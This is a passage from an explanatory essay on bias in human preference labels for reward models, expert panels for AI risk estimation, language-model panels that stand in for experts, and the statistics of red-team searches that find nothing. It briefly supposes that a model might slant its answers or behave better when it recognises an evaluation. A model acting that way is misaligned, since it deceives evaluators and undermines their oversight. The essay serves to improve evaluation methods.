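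Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. Nearly a quarter of annotators rated these two prompts more than 30 points apart, and almost as many did so for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app. The individual differences cancelled out for the app questions, whose average ratings were only 1 point apart, but the averages for the reactor prompts were 15 points apart. Adding more annotators would therefore solve the problem for the app questions but not for the reactor prompts. The reactor prompts may also differ in more than style, since only one openly mentions ignoring alarms.

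The argument that people construct their preferences when asked is older than AI. People may choose one of two options and then rate the other higher, which is hard to explain if they are reporting a fixed ranking. Asking people to verify their answers can also change their preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly defended a swapped choice later changed their preferences, and even their voting intentions, to match it.

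For factual questions, this matters less than it seems. A reviewer who has never thought about the chance that an attack will work again may form an estimate only during the interview, but they base it on knowledge they already have. The next test of the attack can then show whether the estimate was good.

Questions of taste or values have no such test, but a judgment formed during an interview can still be better than a first reaction. Jurors start a trial without a verdict, and we expect them to judge better after hearing the evidence. The annotator who rated the neutral answer about Kanye 87 and then 54 may have valued its balance one time and resented its evasiveness the other. An annotator who considers both qualities together is at least judging the whole reply.

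Interviewers may give annotators opinions instead of helping them form their own. A developer could test for this by randomly assigning annotators to versions of the interview with different interviewers and the arguments in different orders. If the interview helps people form their own views, each person's answers should become more stable over time, and the groups' averages should stay close together. If the averages instead vary with the version, the interview is shaping the answers. Stable answers alone don't show that people formed their own views, because people can also hold firmly to an opinion someone has just given them.

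### Three ways to correct labels afterwards

When interviews are too expensive or the labels already exist, a developer can try to correct for bias statistically. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to comparisons that look biased. They add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(r_A − r_B)), with β = sigmoid(k(θ − D)).

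D is a language model's estimate of the probability that bias led the annotator to choose that reply. The threshold θ determines how high D must be to reduce the weight β substantially, and k determines how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95, while a D of 0.8 gives 0.05. At the start of training, when the scores are equal, the comparison with the lower D has about twenty times as much effect on them as the other.

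Horter and colleagues tested this method on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model trained with the method gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training. Ordinary training on the same labels lowered the rate to under 2 percent. The method needed a judge that recognises the biases, 20 annotated examples of each bias, and further examples with known answers to set k and θ.

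Most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge. In another run, the simulated annotators favoured each answer equally often, so their labels contained no information about which was better, but the model still reached 82.7 percent. If the judge is that good, a developer might as well use it to produce the labels. The method will pass on any biases the judge has. When the judge was hardly better than chance at detecting a bias, the method improved the result by at most one percentage point. A judge that receives only the prompt, the replies and the label also can't detect that a suggestion on the annotator's screen influenced the choice.

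Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the bias instead. They modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer names an attribute that shouldn't count, such as length, and the formula becomes

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + b_k(a_A − a_B)).

Here a is 1 if a reply has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and b_k is how strongly annotator k favours the attribute. A reply's score r comes from the language model itself and rises as the reply becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. Training adjusts the scores and the biases b_k together.

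One test used simulated annotators designed to favour replies signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of replies signed with a woman's name from about half to 96 percent, and the new method removed 81 to 95 percent of such shifts. With labels from 227 real annotators, ordinary DPO made answers up to 96 tokens (pieces of text) longer, and the new method removed about half of the increase. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so removing all of it wouldn't necessarily have been better.

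The method corrects only attributes that the developer has named and a program can detect. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't separate a bias everyone shares from real quality. In the earlier example, where reply B is better by 0.3 but a shared pull of 0.5 favours the longer reply A, the votes would look the same if A really were better by 0.2 and nobody cared about length. So the developer has to decide how much length should count. By default, the method keeps the trained model's use of the attribute close to the reference model's.

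Developers can get around this limit for anchors by hiding them from some annotators. Suppose the tool decides at random who sees a machine's suggestion, and A wins 55 percent of comparisons when the machine suggests it and 43 percent when annotators see no suggestion. The suggestion then raises A's log-odds of winning by about 0.5, which includes the effect of anything useful that annotators learned from it.

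The third approach looks for individual labels that make the reward model worse. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculate

influence of comparison i = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_i.

Here, g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i with respect to the model's parameters, g_trusted is the same gradient for a small set of trusted comparisons, and H is the curvature (Hessian) of the training loss. If the result is positive, giving the comparison more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

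Min and colleagues altered about 7 percent of 15,000 labels to favour longer replies and, in a separate test, 4 percent to favour flattering ones. They then used a small set of trusted comparisons to look for the altered labels. Their method rated a randomly chosen altered label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, where chance would give 50. About 50 well-chosen trusted comparisons were enough. When the preferred replies in the trusted set were long, the figure for length fell to 20 percent, meaning the method usually rated the unaltered label as more suspect.

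Even 80 percent isn't good enough to justify deleting labels automatically. If the influence values follow bell curves, a cutoff that catches half of the altered labels also flags about 12 percent of the unaltered ones. Because unaltered labels are far more numerous, only about a quarter of the flagged labels would be altered. The flagged labels would still be useful for a person to review.

### Who a consistency filter removes

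Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting annotators by their consistency. They found that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so only the reversals beyond that number can be attributed to consistency.

The paper's summary also says that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In the detailed results, 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

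The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, though careful people may also see more danger. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would keep the person who rates everything near 100 and might drop someone who distinguishes mild cases from serious ones. It would also remove one side of a real disagreement about harm, because permissive annotators were more often inconsistent. Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that filtering wouldn't silence a particular group, though the researchers couldn't rule out small effects. They leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

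Filters that compare annotators with the majority threaten minority views because they penalise people who consistently hold a different opinion. Checking people against their own earlier answers avoids this, but it can still penalise honest doubt. An annotator who receives many close pairs will look less reliable than an equally careful colleague with easy ones, so everyone should repeat the same items. There should also be enough repeated items to limit errors due to chance. If a developer drops anyone who gives matching answers on fewer than 7 of 10 repeated items, about 12 percent of annotators whose true consistency is 80 percent will fail, and 38 percent of those whose true consistency is 60 percent will pass.

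Dropping uncertain items has a similar drawback. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs that people had called "much better", because the other labels were less stable. This makes the test cleaner, but it doesn't measure how a model handles close calls. For training, a developer could instead keep both of an annotator's conflicting answers, which together equal a soft label of one half.

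Weighting annotators by their consistency can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose four of ten annotators always choose the longer reply, so they are perfectly consistent whenever the replies differ in length. The other six read carefully and are 70 percent consistent. The weighting raises the biased group's share of the vote from 40 to 49 percent.

High reliability across a dataset does not protect against bias either. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in AI replies, reports reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 across repeated random splits of its data into halves. These figures show that a similar sample of people would give similar results, but any bias those people share would appear in both halves. The computer interview that Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe obtained each point on the curve twice and pointed out contradictions, yet the ranges it produced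 still tended to be too narrow.

Consistency checks are safer for deciding what to ask again than for deciding whose answers to delete. A developer can send items that got inconsistent answers back to several annotators without showing the earlier answers, and ask anyone who changes their answer why. If the developer does filter, publishing the results with and without the filter would let readers see how many verdicts depend on it.

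## Expert protocols in AI risk evaluation and the cost of using them widely

AI researchers already use a method similar to the interview, but with experts instead of annotators. They assemble panels to estimate how much harm an AI system could do, given its test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that somebody has to make this judgment because a benchmark score measures what a system can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it and in what setting.

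### From Delphi to IDEA

Most of these panels follow some version of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. Experts make private estimates and write down their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until they converge. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, say that a three-round study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

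*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol, a modified version of the Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The experts then discuss their estimates, each revises privately, and the organisers combine the revised answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. Experts answer the four-step question, giving a range as well as a best guess. They also do short calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters probe their reasons.

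The private first estimate in IDEA works like a label that an annotator records before seeing a machine's suggestion. After that step, IDEA is more exposed to anchoring than the interview, because the experts see each other's estimates before settling on their final ones.

### Five experts and a question about malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA in a two-hour online workshop. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles for AI models that records how long the fastest human team took on each. For five of the puzzles, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model's help if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They told them that the chance without a model was 25 percent. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle, with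 seven and a half for a first estimate, five for discussion in one of two groups, and two and a half for a final answer.

The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but two of those seven were dropped for misreading what was asked. These are the final answers of the remaining five, in percent.

| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
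|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

The average for the hardest puzzle is 58 percent, but no one gave an answer close to that. Group A thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, where many problems are tangled together. A developer learns more from this disagreement than from the average, since a test closer to a real attack could help settle it.

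The discussions may have widened the gap between the two groups. On the first puzzle, before the experts had seen each other's estimates, all five gave between 25 and 35 percent. By the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about realism and less about difficulty. If the groups shaped their members' views this much, the five answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

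Anchors probably affected the answers too. Everyone saw the 25 percent figure first and worked from the easiest puzzle to the hardest. One expert explained an estimate with "I'll grade it a bit higher than the previous one". Murray and colleagues report that some participants felt their estimates drift upward in this way. They also list the small sample and the short deliberation as limitations. Giving each expert the puzzles in a different order would separate the effect of difficulty from that of order.

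The question also failed the clairvoyance test. Experts asked what defences the victim had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. The later methodology paper specifies that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten, which settles the last point.

In a later, larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates about one attack scenario. The experts' answers varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but publish them so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

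### Language models in place of experts

A full study of one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz use models for every role. Five panellists run on the same model, each with a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another model, the mediator, summarises the arguments for higher and lower estimates without attribution, and the panellists then revise their estimates.

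Nobody can observe the true risk of a future attack, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on numbers they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores.

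Predicting benchmark scores is easier than estimating risk. Most of the success came from knowing the agents' names, and the correlations were weak or negative when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names. A panel that recognises a strong model can place it between its neighbours on a ranked list, but no such list exists for the success rate of future ransomware attacks. The panellists were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

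Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. On the malware question, the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points and had not resolved their disagreement. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by 5 points on average, so it in effect reproduced one side of that disagreement. On sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates were about half the human experts' median.

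In the ransomware study, the briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability, although Claude's still rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level. This supports settling the definition before asking for numbers. However, the researchers looked for an ambiguity because the models disagreed with the humans, so they could easily have missed one that happened to bring the answers closer together.

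The biggest worry is that simulated experts share a bias. In the ransomware study, first estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between personas on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After mediation, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Adding more personas would therefore be like adding more annotators who see the same anchor. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. Even that could miss a bias that all the models learned from similar training data.

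Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report similar reservations in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop of 22 experts and their own later analysis. Models that estimate the danger of AI are judging systems much like themselves, and more capable models might slant their answers if they recognise an evaluation. Policymakers may also distrust the results even when they are accurate. Still, the participants strongly wanted researchers to test using models this way, because people who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are rare and expensive.

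A more basic problem for human panels is that there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model instead, for instance by comparing a panel's estimate with a randomised trial of how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They also see reliance on experts as partly making up for weak tests. Similarly, if a reviewer of a red-team report can rerun the attack, that is usually more useful than an interview about how severe it looks.

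### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose a red team spends two weeks trying to make a chatbot reveal other users' data, and fails. If the developer asks a panel how safe the chatbot is now, the experts will probably give a general impression. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the answer depends on two more specific probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that this procedure would have produced a finding if the system had the fault. The other, q₀, is the chance that it would have produced one even if the system was acceptable, for example because a judge mistook invented data for real data. After a search that finds nothing,

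odds of a fault = earlier odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If the panel thought a fault was 50 percent likely beforehand, the earlier odds are 1.

| q₁ | q₀ | Chance of a fault after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 41% |

Kaur uses the first two pairs of values to show that a high attack success rate means little if the team claims to find something in nearly every system. The last two rows cover a team that reproduces each finding before reporting it, so false alarms are very rare. The result then depends almost entirely on q₁, so the panel should spend most of its time on q₁.

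The developer can also measure q₁ by running the same exercise on systems known to have the fault. Kaur says AI companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure finds the fault in them. If the team tests only ten such systems and finds the fault in nine, the 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If q₁ is 55 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, the chance of a fault after finding nothing is 33 percent instead of 10. The real rate could be lower still if the chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test.

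An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second campaign counts as a separate trial only if different people start from scratch. Two independent campaigns like the one in the first row would reduce the chance of a fault to 1.2 percent. If both teams overlook the same faults, perhaps because both test only in English, the second campaign adds very little.

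Results from a fixed list of prompts are easier to interpret. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful reply, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57 percent. That still allows up to 5,700 harmful replies per million similar requests. Prompts written from shared templates aren't independent, so the true limit would be higher.

The panel should estimate q₁ and q₀ before it learns the result. Otherwise, experts who want the system released have a reason to decide afterwards that the search was thorough.

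### What an interview costs per label

The malware workshop used about 16 hours of experts' time to produce five probabilities, more than three hours for each. The manual's interviews take 30 to 90 minutes, though Staël von Holstein and Matheson say the encoding phase can take as little as five or ten minutes if the interviewer needs only a few points. An annotator usually spends about a minute on a comparison.

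The table shows the cost of a project with 100,000 comparisons. The "hardest 5 percent" are the 5,000 closest pairs, where wrong labels seem to harm a reward model's rankings most. Each interview replaces one ordinary one-minute judgment.

| Design | Working hours | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per comparison | 1,667 | – |
| Ten-minute interview for every comparison, run by software | 16,667 | 10 times |
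| Ten-minute interview for the hardest 5%, run by software | 2,417 | +45% |
| The same, with a human interviewer | 3,250 | +95% |
| One-hour interview for the hardest 5%, with a human interviewer | 11,583 | 7 times |
| 40 seconds of extra questions for the hardest 5% | 1,722 | +3% |

The 45 percent figure applies only if the developer already knows which pairs are hard. If annotators first have to judge every pair to find out, the total is 2,500 hours, or 50 percent more than the basic project.

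The time spent on a ten-minute interview could also go to ten quick judgments of the same pair. In the earlier example, ratings have individual errors of 20 points and an anchor adds 8 to all of them. The average of ten quick ratings is then typically off by 10.2 points, while one interviewed rating is typically off by 20, even if the interview removes the anchor entirely but leaves the individual error unchanged. For a single red-team report, the developer should therefore hire more reviewers rather than interview one.

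The comparison changes across a whole dataset, which is what a reward model learns from. Averaging over 5,000 items almost eliminates individual errors with either method, but the 8-point shift remains in the quick ratings. An interview that reduced this shift by only one point would give a more accurate average.

Using interviews to measure the shift may take even less time. Interviewing annotators about 500 randomly chosen items would take 83 hours, or 5 percent of the basic project's hours. Comparing their ratings with other people's quick ratings of the same items would estimate the shift to within about 2.5 points. The developer could then correct the rest of the data, if the interviews remove the anchor and the shift is similar from item to item.

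The motivating and structuring phases don't have to be repeated for every item. Before the project starts, an interviewer could spend an hour with each of 20 annotators discussing how the pay scheme might sway them and what the question leaves unclear. This would take 40 hours, including the interviewer's time, and add 2.4 percent.

### Cheaper ways to interview

The manual includes a session with a computer program that used the interval technique, asking the user to rank two or three ranges at a time. Seven sets of questions produced five points on the curve. The session took about 25 minutes, though an experienced user would have needed 10 to 15, and cost around $9 in the 1970s.

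Staël von Holstein and Matheson blamed the lack of personal interaction for the overly narrow ranges that such programs produced. They still saw a use for the programs where a decision was too minor to justify an interviewer, or where an organisation used probabilities regularly. Annotation arguably fits both descriptions, since each label matters little and annotators give thousands of them.

A language model could supply some of the missing interaction. It could detect that an annotator is assuming the user is an adult, and prompt them to consider whether their answer would change for a child. But it could also introduce new anchors. A question such as "Isn't this reply rather risky?" suggests an answer, and a model that interviews every annotator would bias them all in the same direction. The simulated panels illustrate this risk, because their mediator moved panellists toward agreement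 whether or not they were right. A safer design would have the model select questions from an approved list, without seeing any suggested label or offering an opinion. The developer could also use two different models as interviewers and check whether the average answers differ between the two groups of annotators.

A short form is the cheapest option. For a hard comparison, it could ask three things:

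1. What is the best reason to prefer each reply?
2. Is there anything you would need to know before choosing?
3. If we picked one member of the panel at random, how likely is it that they would prefer reply A?

These questions borrow from the conditioning, structuring and encoding phases. The form can't follow up on a strange answer, and annotators may start pasting in stock reasons after the first hundred items. Using the form only on hard pairs would help reduce both the pasting and the cost.

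### A trial that tests each phase

The experiments on separate phases used different people and tasks, so adding up their effects won't show what a whole interview would do. A factorial trial could test all the phases together. For each annotator, the software would make an independent coin toss for each of the five phases to decide whether to include it. Every annotator would predict what share of an expert panel had judged a given reply harmful, and the researchers would already have the panel's votes.

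| Phase | With the phase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating | A conversation about what might sway the answer | A conversation about how to use the software |
| Structuring | A question that specifies the panel, the user and the meaning of "harmful" | "What share of experts would call this harmful?" |
| Conditioning | One reason on each side before answering | A summary of the reply before answering |
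| Encoding | A few bets | A single number |
| Verifying | New bets that test the answer, with any contradictions pointed out | A second reading of the reply |

Where possible, the alternatives in the last column should take about as long as the real phases. Otherwise, a phase might seem to work only because it made people spend more time on the item.

To test whether the phases reduce bias, the researchers would have to introduce bias deliberately. They would show a random half of the annotators a machine's estimate that is too high, and the other half one that is too low. Separately, they would offer a random half a small bonus for high answers. They would need both the anchor and the bonus because a conversation about motives could reduce motivated bias without changing the anchor's effect.

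The main outcomes would be the gaps between the two anchor groups and between people with and without the bonus. The researchers should also measure how far answers fall from the panel's actual votes. Some items should include accurate suggestions, to show whether a phase makes people reject good advice as well as bad. Repeating a few items a week later would measure consistency, and the software would record the time taken and how many people quit. The researchers could also spend equal paid hours collecting preference comparisons with and without the most promising phases, train a reward model on each set, and test which model better predicts new people's choices.

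If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a phase that halves an 8-point anchor gap takes about 3,100 independent ratings. The factorial design can test all five phases with the same ratings. Using a stricter threshold to allow for five tests raises the number to about 4,700, while five separate trials would need five times as many. At ten minutes per rating, the factorial trial would take about 780 hours, which is less than the 833 hours needed to interview annotators once about the hardest 5 percent of a single project.

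Five coin tosses produce 32 combinations of interview phases, with only about 150 people in each, too few to learn much about any particular combination. The phases' effects may also overlap. If conditioning already removes the anchor, encoding will look useless because there is no anchoring left to correct. The researchers should therefore assign about 500 more people to either the full interview or none of it. With roughly 800 people in those two groups combined, they could detect whether the whole interview removes the 8-point gap.
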